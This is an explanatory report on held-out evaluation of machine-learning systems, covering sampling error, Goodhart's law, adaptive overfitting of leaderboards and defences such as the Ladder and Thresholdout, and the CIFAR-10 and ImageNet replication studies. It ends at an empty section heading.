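# Held-out evaluation: fitting the test items and generalising robustly

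## Training data, test data and why a score may not carry over

Held-out evaluation tests a learned system, such as one that labels photographs, filters spam or answers questions in English, on cases its builders kept out of its training. The builders use the score to estimate how the system will do on inputs that nobody has collected yet. The practice spread through AI research after the late 1980s. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA, the research agency of the US military, began at that time to set concrete problems with public data for solving them and to score the solutions on data the researchers had not seen. Most public tests of AI systems, called benchmarks, descend from that plan.

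### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. A learning algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model that differ in choices the algorithm doesn't make, such as how large the network is or when training stops. The test set should be used only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version performs on new cases. Some researchers use "validation" and "test" interchangeably, but any set whose scores a developer looks at while deciding which version to keep has served as a validation set, whatever it is called.

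The rest of this report uses two error rates. The empirical error is the share of the test items that a model gets wrong, so a model that mislabels 12 of 100 photographs has an empirical error of 12%. The population error is the rate at which it would go wrong over the whole distribution that the items came from. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) write these as L_S, for a test set S, and L_D, for the distribution D that it came from. The population error is the one builders care about, but they can never calculate it exactly, because nobody knows the precise form of the distribution or can draw an endless supply of items from it (*Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*).

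So the empirical error has to serve as an estimate of the population error. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for it to be a good one: the test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough items.

### Why the model must be independent of the items

If the builders finish a model before anyone draws the test items, each item is like a coin toss that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the population error. Over many items, the share of wrong answers settles near that probability, which is why a small sample can carry information about millions of unseen items. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain that the estimate is valid because the predictor is independent of the held-out data.

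Suppose a model has a lookup table with the answers to a test's 100 true-or-false questions, and guesses at random on any other question. It will score 100% on the test and about 50% on another 100 true-or-false questions. The test score is an accurate count of right answers, but it doesn't predict how the model will do on unseen questions, because the model got each test question right by looking it up, and unseen questions aren't in the table.

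A milder version of this can happen without cheating. For example, two models that have learned nothing might answer true-or-false questions by guessing independently, each being right half the time. If a builder runs both on the same 100 items, keeps the one with the higher score and reports that score, it will average nearly 53%. Neither model has seen the items, but the higher score comes from luck on them, so the chosen model will still average 50% on a new true-or-false test.

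Confidence intervals do not protect against this because, as Dwork and colleagues stress, their guarantee holds only if the analyst chose the procedure without examining the data. In statistical theory, researchers should therefore keep the test set locked away. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on why benchmarks have worked at all, observes that machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet for everyone to use.

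### How many items are enough

Even a perfectly independent test is a sample, so a model's score depends partly on which questions were drawn. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen, infinite population. If a model's accuracy on n such questions is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors.

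For 100 items and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 points, and the interval runs about 10 points either way. A score of 50% is then compatible with a true accuracy of 40% or 60%. Making the interval a tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many items, so with 10,000 items the standard error is half a point and the interval runs about 1 point either way. These are the widest intervals for each number of items, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%.

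Many of the tests that researchers run on language models are relatively small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, list AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. At 50% accuracy, 500 items give an interval of a little over 4 points either way. At 15 items the formula becomes unreliable. A model that solves all 15 has p = 1, so its standard error is zero, as though it were known to make no errors on the whole population of problems. The Wilson interval, an alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, puts the model's true accuracy at about 80% or higher. In their simulations the usual 95% interval was slightly too narrow even at 100 items, where it contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that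 statistical testing was rare.

The number of items can also be misleading, because items often come in families of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, held the number of items fixed and varied only the number of families. A small mathematics model answered 100 school problems, drawn either from 100 different templates or from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Over repeated draws, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with 10. An ordinary 95% interval, which does not account for families, contained the correct value in only 51% of the draws from 10 templates. The extra variants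 added little information because the model usually solved either most of a template's variants or few of them.

### Taking a drop in score apart

Suppose that someone builds a second test set for the same task and the model does worse on it. Sampling error is one possible reason and adaptation to the old items is another. The new items may also simply be different. Recht and colleagues separate these. Write S and D for the old test set and its distribution, and S′ and D′ for the new ones. Then

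L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

This identity holds for any model and any pair of tests, because L_D and L_D′ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The first term, L_S − L_D, is the adaptivity gap. It measures how far the old test understates the model's population error because the builders, or the training, have fitted the model to those items, and it also includes chance variation from the original draw. The second term, L_D − L_D′, is the distribution gap, the systematic difference in this model's error between the two sources. The third term, L_D′ − L_S′, is sampling error in the new test. Recht and colleagues call this the "generalization gap", a name that is easy to confuse with the other two.

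An invented example shows how the parts add up. An image classifier has an error of 10% on the old test and 22% on the new one, so its accuracy drops by 12 points. Suppose we also know the population error, which nobody can observe in practice, and it is 13% on the old source and 21% on the new.

| Part | Calculation | Points of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity gap | 10 − 13 = −3 | 3 |
| Distribution gap | 13 − 21 = −8 | 8 |
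| Sampling error | 21 − 22 = −1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 − 22 = −12 | 12 |

The minus signs arise because the formula subtracts the new, larger error from the old one. The 3 points did not reflect real ability, as a fresh test from the old source would have shown. The 8 points reflect harder or unfamiliar pictures, and more varied training data might recover some of them. The last point is bad luck, which a larger test would tend to reduce.

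Without the oracle, a builder sees only the 10 and the 22. If the new test has 10,000 items, sampling error can account for about one point of the gap, but the other 11 could be split between adaptivity and distribution in any proportion, and a single model's results can't show the split. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models from a decade of research on rebuilt versions of the photograph benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They reasoned that if adaptivity caused the drop, later models should lose more on a new test, because their builders had tuned against the old one for longer. The later models did not lose more.

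A distribution gap doesn't necessarily mean the model is defective, since people also make more mistakes on blurred photographs than on sharp ones. Whether the 8-point gap matters depends on which source is more like the images the classifier will be used on.

### New items, shifted items and hostile items

"Generalising" can mean several things, and a system can manage one of them and fail at another. The easiest is doing well on new items from the same source as the training data. Doing well under distribution shift, when the items come from a systematically different source, is harder. Doing well on items that an opponent has picked to cause errors is a different kind of generalising again.

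Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, repeats a standard example of a system that does well on new items from the same source but fails on others. An image classifier learns that grass predicts "cow", because the cows in its training photographs stand on grass. It passes a test on new photographs from the same collection, where the cows also stand on grass, but fails when the cows are on a beach. It would still pass the test if there were 10,000 items or if nobody had ever opened the test set. An independent test set guards against fitting the particular items, but not against a shortcut that works on both the training and test items. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the general point that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score on it cannot show that the model will perform well once the distribution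 changes. That seems right as a claim about proof, but how often models with high scores also perform well after such a change is an empirical question.

An attacker chooses inputs to make the classifier fail, unlike the people who took the beach photographs. Suppose a filter misses 1% of malicious files when they are not chosen to exploit its mistakes. If an attacker tries 200 variants of one file, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. (Real variants of a file resemble each other, so the true figure could be well below this.) The filter's population error is the same in both cases, but it is an average, so it is a poor guide to the worst case that matters to the attacker, which is the largest error that any permitted change to the input can produce.

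Published results support the distinction between doing well on held-out data and generalising robustly. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, reported that common techniques for coping with distribution shift did not help against them. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a proof by Hao and Zhang that some models which generalise well on same-source data become increasingly vulnerable to adversarial attack as their training sample grows, even when the true rule they are learning is robust.

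Training a network to resist an opponent's changes also protects it against other changes, but only within limits. If a network withstands every change of a given size to an image, it also withstands random noise of that size. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) therefore describes robustness against an opponent as a lower bound on robustness to any change the opponent was allowed to make. Moving a cow from a field to a beach changes the image too much for this guarantee to apply. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that training against hostile changes did not necessarily improve performance on unseen kinds of image, although the resistance to such changes did carry over to them. The phrase "robust generalisation" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which of these abilities it refers to.

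### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All these scores stand in for something that builders cannot observe. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about abilities such as mathematical reasoning, which nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. A training proxy is the measurable score on which builders optimise a system in place of what they want, and the general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) expresses the mechanism as M = G + ξ, where M is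 the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. Selecting for the highest M favours a high G, but it also favours a high ξ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidates will not generally be the best. The harm depends on how large the discrepancies can get. If they follow a bell curve, the paper on value alignment finds only a weak effect. If extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the very highest scores a higher M can go with a lower G. The two guessing models are a mild case, because chance can raise a score on 100 items only by a limited amount. The lookup table is closer to the severe case, because it has a perfect score and no ability at all, and a builder who looked only for the highest score would choose it over a model that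 gets 95% through real ability.

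## How repeated scoring leaks a test set

A builder can fit a model to a test without seeing the answers. Each score gives the builder a little information about them, and choosing new models based on earlier scores on the same test gradually works that information into the models, which is called adaptive overfitting. In the last section, keeping the luckier of two guessing models gained 3 points on a test of 100 items, and someone who can keep submitting models can gain far more.

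Machine-learning competitions are a clear case, as Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, gives entrants a labelled training set and a second set without labels. Entrants can submit predictions for the second set many times, and a public leaderboard ranks the teams by their best score so far. Kaggle computes those scores on only part of the hidden labels, typically 30%, and uses the rest once, after the competition closes, to decide the winner.

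### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack on such leaderboards that needs no machine learning and no look at the data. Moritz Hardt nicknamed it "wacky boosting", after boosting, a family of methods that combine many weak predictors into a strong one. When the labels are true or false, it goes like this:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
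2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each item, take the label that most of the kept lists give it, and submit the resulting list.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden labels and the attacker submits 400 random lists. A random list gets 2,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of √(4,000 × 0.25), or about 32 labels. About 200 of the lists will score above 2,000, and the attacker keeps those. The upper half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept lists average about 2,025 correct labels, or about 50.63%.

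That is a tiny lead, but the vote combines 200 of them. On any one scored item, each kept list is right with probability 0.5063, so the expected number of correct votes is 101.26, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25), or 7.07. The majority is right when more than 100 votes are correct. Under the normal approximation, the chance of that is Φ(1.26/7.07), or about 57%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The final list therefore gets about 2,280 of the 4,000 scored labels right. On fresh items it gets 50%, because no score depended on their labels and the votes are still coin tosses.

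If the attacker had kept only the best of the 400 random lists, it would have scored about 52%. The same approximation gives the vote a lead over chance of about 0.225 × √(k/n) while the lead is small, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of scored labels. Four times as many submissions therefore roughly double the lead. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, and the leaderboard used 4,000 of them. The public score kept improving with more submissions, while the final list stayed at chance on the other 8,000. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) used a more efficient version that reverses every label in a below-average list instead of discarding the list. On 1,000 labels, it reached about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

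Hardt also estimated how far the trick might have raised an entrant's rank in the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle competition with a prize pool of $3 million. The labels were positive numbers, so he started from two sets of predictions. Each submission took its prediction for each case at random from one set or the other. He kept the submissions that scored better than the average of the two sets, and used a majority vote among them to decide which set to use for each case. In his model, this moved the entrant from about 150th place to 6th within 700 submissions. One real team made 671. He did not have the true labels, so he modelled them from information that Kaggle had released, and he warned readers not to treat the numbers as definitive. The climb would not have won any money, because the prize depended on labels that the public leaderboard never used.

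### Why the usual guarantee fails

If someone fixes a model before anyone draws the test items, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading its score can be. The probability that the empirical error on n items differs from the population error by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). For k such models, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times as large, because the chance that any of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. This step is the union bound. Setting 2k × exp(−2ε²n) to 5% gives

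ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n))

With 4,000 items, the error bound is 2.1 points for one model, 3.5 points for 400 and 4.7 points for a million. For k models and n items, the error is of order √((log k)/n), so testing many more models increases it only slightly.

Wacky boosting used 401 submissions, and its final score was 7 points away from the true accuracy, about twice the error the formula allows. The formula applies to the first 400 lists because they were random. The attacker then built the last list from their scores, so it was not independent of the test items, and this single adaptive step was enough to break the guarantee.

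A proof can cover adaptive submissions by counting every list the entrant might submit in response to any possible sequence of scores. An exact score on 4,000 labels can take 4,001 values, so there are 4,001^400 possible sequences of 400 scores, and each might lead to a different final list. For k scores on n labels, a union bound over all these lists gives an error of order √(k log n/n). Here the bound is about 64 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

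The true worst case is nearly that bad. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves that the majority vote can produce an error of order √(k/n) for any k up to n. In the proof, a constant fraction of the random submissions beat chance by at least about 1/√n. Taking a majority vote of m of these submissions multiplies this lead by about √m, and m is proportional to k. The error therefore grows with the number of submissions as √k, whereas for models fixed in advance it grows as √(log k).

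Once k reaches about n, the attacker doesn't need statistics, because changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rises or falls reveals all 4,000 labels in 4,001 submissions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, observe that this limit is inherent in reporting exact averages. They note that the number of items must grow in proportion to the number of questions if the questions are adaptive, but only with the logarithm of that number if they are fixed in advance. The textbook remedy is to collect fresh items for every adaptive question, which is usually expensive and often impractical.

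Organisers have mostly limited how often entrants may submit, which keeps k down, and rounded the scores. Rounding to five decimal places gives almost no protection, because the attack still works when scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

### Shorter answers and the Ladder

The counting argument also suggests reducing the leak by giving answers that can take fewer values. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, state the rule in terms of description length, the number of bits needed to write down everything the analyst has been told. Suppose any model fixed in advance has a probability of at most β of getting a badly misleading score. If the analyst receives b bits about the held-out set before choosing the model, that probability is at most 2^b × β, because b bits can lead the analyst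 to at most 2^b different models.

With 4,000 items, the probability that a fixed model's score is off by more than 5 points is at most about 4 in a billion. After 20 bits of feedback it is still at most 0.4%. After 30 bits the bound exceeds 1 and says nothing. One exact score takes about 12 bits, so the guarantee runs out at the third. (The bound describes the worst case, so running out of it doesn't mean that a builder has overfitted.)

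Yes-or-no answers leak much less about the test set, especially when nearly all of them are the same. If an analyst asks 400 times whether a model has failed a check and gets "yes" at most twice, there are only 80,201 possible sequences of answers, so together they reveal at most about 16 bits. SparseValidate, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, limits leakage this way by no longer answering once it has reported a set number of failures.

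Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies the same idea to leaderboards. The organiser picks a step size η, say 1 point, and then does the following:

1. Start with a displayed error R of infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, compute its empirical error on the hidden labels.
3. If this error is below R − η, set R to the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise leave R alone.
4. Display R.

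If a submission is not a clear improvement, the Ladder shows the entrant the old number again. It only has to keep the displayed error close to the population error of the best model so far, not score every submission accurately. Blum and Hardt call the largest gap between these two errors the leaderboard error. The narrower goal matters because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² general adaptive questions.

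The displayed error lies between 0 and 1 and falls by about a step η each time it changes, so it can change only about 1/η times. A list of which submissions changed it, and to what, describes everything the entrant has learned and takes roughly (1/η) × log(k/η) bits. A union bound over the possible histories then gives a sampling error of order √(log(k/η)/(ηn)), and rounding adds an error of about η. A larger step increases the rounding error, while a smaller one leaks more information. The two errors balance when η is about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which is also the order of the leaderboard error. Zheng used a shorter encoding to reduce it to (log(k)/n)^(1/3).

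Blum and Hardt also proved a lower bound of order √(log k/n), which holds for every scoring method even if all the models are fixed in advance. If one of k models is better than the rest by ε, finding it takes on the order of (log k)/ε² items.

The Ladder's guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, the theorem's formula allows an error of more than 20 points even at the best step size. The Ladder did far better than this in simulations of wacky boosting, where its score stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of k random lists. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by chance, so random lists soon stop producing feedback and the attacker has only a handful of lists to combine.

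For these simulations Blum and Hardt used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It compares each new submission with the previous best item by item, and updates the displayed score if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. They also ran it on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, and the top ten changed by only a few swaps, none of them statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so this test mainly shows that the Ladder barely distorts the rankings when there is little overfitting to prevent.

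### Noisier answers

Random noise in the answers can also limit overfitting, even when the answers are long. The relevant theory is differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to let analysts study a dataset without learning about any individual in it. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any single item changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. (This ε is a privacy parameter and has nothing to do with the error above.)

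To see why this helps, suppose the organiser had replaced one held-out item with a fresh one from the same source before the competition began. With exact scores, wacky boosting would have produced a list slightly favouring the new item's label. With differentially private scores, the entrant would have had nearly the same chance of submitting any given model. Since the choice of model hardly depended on which of the two items was in the test, the model can't be much better on the original than on the fresh one. The same is true of every other item, so on average the score must be close to what fresh items would give. In *Preserving Statistical Validity*, Dwork and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the score is close to the truth with high probability.

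Anything computed from differentially private answers is itself differentially private, so the organiser can rely on the guarantee without knowing the entrant's strategy, as long as that strategy uses only those answers. The guarantee weakens as the organiser gives more answers, because the privacy losses add up.

Fairly small noise can hide any single item without obscuring the score, because one item out of 4,000 moves an average by at most 0.025 points, while ordinary sampling error is about 0.8 points. For k general questions, with k no larger than n, the best error bound Hardt reported in 2017 was of order k^(1/4)/√n, ignoring logarithms. With 400 questions, k^(1/4) is about 4.5, compared with 20 for the √k of exact scores.

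Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise to both the Ladder's comparison with the previous best and the error it displays. This reduces the leaderboard error from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−0.4), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Hardt also proved that a leaderboard cannot do better than n^(−1/3) if it displays numbers close to the empirical error whenever it updates, as the original Ladder does. His proof uses an attacker who already knows the labels of some easy items. The attacker gets these wrong at first and then corrects a few at a time, so that submissions keep setting new records and the display keeps changing.

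In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the attack. For 4,000 labels, that is a standard deviation of 4.7 points on a displayed score, which would hide most of the differences competitors care about.

The table shows how many held-out items each approach would need for an error of 1 point, ignoring constants and logarithms. The figures are useful for comparing the rows but not for planning a test.

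| Method of scoring | Order of the error | Items for an error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, models fixed in advance | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Shaky Ladder, adaptive submissions | n^(−0.4) | 100,000 |
| Ladder, adaptive submissions | n^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 |
| Exact scores, 400 adaptive submissions | √(400/n) | 4,000,000 |

On this rough scale, reporting exact scores would need fewer test items than using the Ladder if there were fewer than about 100 adaptive submissions. As of 2017, nobody had shown whether an adaptive leaderboard could reach a rate of n^(−1/2). Hardt conjectured that it could, but he also showed that any improvement on his own rate would improve the best known results for general adaptive questions, where progress had stalled.

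### Thresholdout

The Ladder suits a competition in which entrants submit lists of labels. Thresholdout, from Dwork and colleagues' paper on holdout reuse, is for an analyst who has a training set and wants to check many findings against a held-out set. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the held-out data only by sending queries to the algorithm. A query is any function that gives each item a value between 0 and 1. If it gives 1 to the items a model labels correctly and 0 to the rest, its mean is the model's accuracy.

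In the pseudocode below, Laplace(s) means a fresh random number from a symmetric distribution centred on zero, with a typical size of s.

```
Input: training set, held-out set, threshold T, noise scale s, budget B

limit = T + Laplace(2s)
for each query q:
    if B < 1: refuse to answer
    else:
        train = mean of q on the training set
        held  = mean of q on the held-out set
        if |held - train| > limit + Laplace(4s):
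            B = B - 1
            limit = T + Laplace(2s)
            answer held + Laplace(s)
        else:
            answer train
```

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a model's accuracy is 80% on the training set. If its accuracy is 79% on the held-out set, Thresholdout will almost certainly return 80%, and the analyst learns only that the two figures roughly agree. If the held-out accuracy is 60%, Thresholdout will return about 60% and reduce the budget by one.

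The noise in the comparison makes the total privacy loss depend on the budget B, not on the number of queries. When the means agree, the answer comes from the training set, which the analyst already has. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than n².

They demonstrated the algorithm on 20,000 generated items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, split evenly into a training set and a held-out set. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlations with the label had the same sign on both sets and were both larger in magnitude than about one standard deviation. About one attribute in twenty would pass by chance. The analyst then chose up to 500 of these, taking those with the strongest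 training correlations, and built a classifier by summing them, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation.

This classifier was over 63% accurate on both the training set and the held-out set, but only 50% accurate on fresh data. The mechanism is the same as in wacky boosting, with attributes in place of random lists. Comparing the training and held-out accuracies would not have exposed the problem, because the analyst had used both sets to choose the attributes and had fitted both sets equally.

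When the analyst checked the correlations through Thresholdout instead, they overfitted the held-out set essentially not at all, and the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the true accuracy, a gap the threshold allows. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes did carry a weak signal, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout had prevented overfitting without hiding all the useful information.

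### What the remedies cost

Both remedies need a lot of held-out data for their guarantees to be useful. Zheng estimated that the Ladder needs about 1,000 labels for a precision of 10 points and a million for 1 point, and noted that an organiser with a million spare labels might do better to let entrants train on them. Thresholdout's theorem requires even more data. For 400 queries, a tolerance of 10 points, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of one overfitted query, its formulas give about 1.6 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those values for direct use, and their experiment used 10,000 items and looser settings, but at that size the evidence for the method comes from the simulation rather than the proof.

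The Ladder also depends on identifying who is submitting. It shows each account its own best score, so an attacker who opens a new account for every submission gets an exact or nearly exact score each time, and wacky boosting works again. Zheng's bound for someone with M accounts is (M log k/n)^(1/3), which grows faster with M than with k. Publishing only exact ranks doesn't solve this. An attacker with two accounts can change one answer at a time and watch whether one account overtakes the other, which eventually reveals every label.

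Zheng found another weakness in the version that sets its own step. An attacker can start with half the answers true and half false, then swap one of each at a time. If both changes happen to be right, the error falls by 2/n. The two submissions are otherwise identical, so the standard deviation of their differences is tiny and an improvement of only about 1.4/n is enough to update the displayed score. The score changes, and the attacker learns two labels. A fixed step of 1 point would have hidden a change this small, but it would also have hidden a real improvement of half a point.

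An analyst who keeps overfitting uses up Thresholdout's budget, and the algorithm then stops returning results, even for models that would have passed its check. Its estimates can also be off by about the threshold, which matters when comparing models that differ by less than that.

Both methods control only what people learn through scores. They don't prevent contamination, where test items reach a model through its training data, and they assume that later cases come from the same distribution as the test. The theory behind them may also help explain why ordinary reuse can be less harmful than the worst case. Wacky boosting extracts information from hundreds of meaningless scores, whereas many builders look at a score mainly to see whether the latest model clearly beats the last one. Blum and Hardt point out that a builder who uses a test only in this way is in effect running the Ladder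 by hand. That would fit what *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found, which was little sign of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions.

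## What rebuilt test sets and competition records show

In the worst case, as with wacky boosting, a few hundred adaptive submissions can make a test score meaningless. By 2019, researchers had been reusing the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years, often tuning their models directly on the test items. If ordinary research had the same effect as wacky boosting, much of the decade's apparent progress would not have carried over to new images.

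### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 100 times as many pixels per picture. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures. The cleanest check would have used a second test set that the original builders had split off at random and kept hidden, but the researchers knew of none.

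The new CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the benchmark came from. Its mix of keywords within each class matched the original's. Two of the researchers, both graduate students, did the labelling, which paid students had done for the original.

For ImageNet, the researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw 48 candidates at a time and selected the ones that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers also showed workers original ImageNet pictures to estimate how often they selected those. They then chose ten new pictures for each class, 10,000 in all, with a spread of selection frequencies similar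 to that of the originals.

Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. When an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the model's top five guesses, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%. That is between the winning scores in ImageNet's annual competition in 2013 (89%) and 2014 (93%), so the drop equalled about five years of progress.

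The order of the models hardly changed, however. The largest moves near the top were between models too close to separate: the one that rose from fourth place to first and the one that fell from first to third both scored 72.2% on the new pictures. A straight line predicted the new accuracies well from the old ones, in percent:

- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

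The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes were 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19.

### Why slopes above 1 count against adaptive overfitting

The later models' gains were larger on the new test than on the old one. According to the fitted line, a CIFAR-10 model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old test improved from about 79% to 88% on the new one. If years of tuning had mainly fitted the later models to the old test items, their gains would have been smaller on the new pictures, and the slope would have been below 1. In the extreme case, scores on the new test would have stayed flat while scores on the old one kept rising.

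However, harder pictures alone can produce a slope above 1, so the test is less strict than it looks. In a simple model from Recht and colleagues, each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new pictures are harder by a constant amount, an accuracy of Φ(a) becomes Φ(a − d) for some fixed d. Strong classifiers lose less accuracy because they have fewer borderline pictures to get wrong.

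This allows a sharper check of whether the best models do worse than a uniform increase in difficulty predicts. One mid-ranked CIFAR-10 network fell from 93.5% on the old test to 85.2% on the new one, which gives d = 0.47. That value predicts a new-test score of 95.3% for the best model, which scored 95.5%, and 72.4% for a much weaker model with 85.6% on the old test, which scored 73.1%. These results show no sign that later models had fitted the old items more closely. On ImageNet, AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The same calculation predicts 73.7% for the best model, which scored 72.2%. Extra fitting could explain that 1.5-point shortfall, but so could sampling error or a wider spread of difficulty in the new pictures.

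Neither check would detect overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on new data by the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out would probably require a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution.

### How the choice of pictures moved the scores

If adaptive overfitting didn't cause the drop, differences in the pictures probably did. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet tests from the same Flickr candidates, changing only the rule for choosing among them. They also checked the pictures in all three tests by hand and removed any with wrong labels.

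| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original's spread of frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule moved the average score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the least and most accurate of the tested convolutional networks that improved on AlexNet. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs that most workers had recognised, so it is fair to call the models brittle. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures that models most often got wrong as on the old ones. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial changes fell almost exactly on the same line as the others, so its training gave no protection against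 this shift.

Part of the ImageNet drop, however, came from a statistical mistake in the rebuilding. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced it to the small number of workers who judged each picture. With ten workers, the measured selection frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one. The Flickr candidates included many poor pictures, so a high measured frequency often overstated the true one. This was less likely for the original ImageNet pictures, which had already passed a quality filter. Matching the two sets on measured frequency therefore left the new set with slightly worse pictures than the original.

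Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair ones will land heads every time. Those look identical to the rigged coins until you flip them again.

They also calculated the size of the effect in a simplified model, where true frequencies follow beta distributions with parameters α and β for Flickr and α + 1 and β for ImageNet. With n workers per picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the rebuilt set follows the intended ImageNet distribution, and the rest follows the unfiltered Flickr one. If α and β are both 2, the unfiltered Flickr share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

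The original check could not have revealed this, because Recht and colleagues scored the new pictures using the same readings they had used to choose them. The new pictures' average frequency of 73%, against 71% for the old ones, was therefore overfitted. When Engstrom and colleagues showed every new picture and a sample of the old ones to 40 fresh workers each, the new pictures averaged 80.7% and the old ones 85.2%.

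Correcting for the difference with a fitted model of the true frequencies shrank the ImageNet drop from 11.7 points to an estimated 3.6, give or take 1.5. Reweighting the pictures by the new readings left 5.7 points, and a standard correction for the remaining noise left 4.6. The remaining drop reflects both ordinary differences between the two sets of pictures and any adaptive overfitting. If those other differences didn't make the new pictures easier, the uniform overfitting that the slopes could not exclude averaged at most a few points.

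### A hundred and twenty Kaggle competitions

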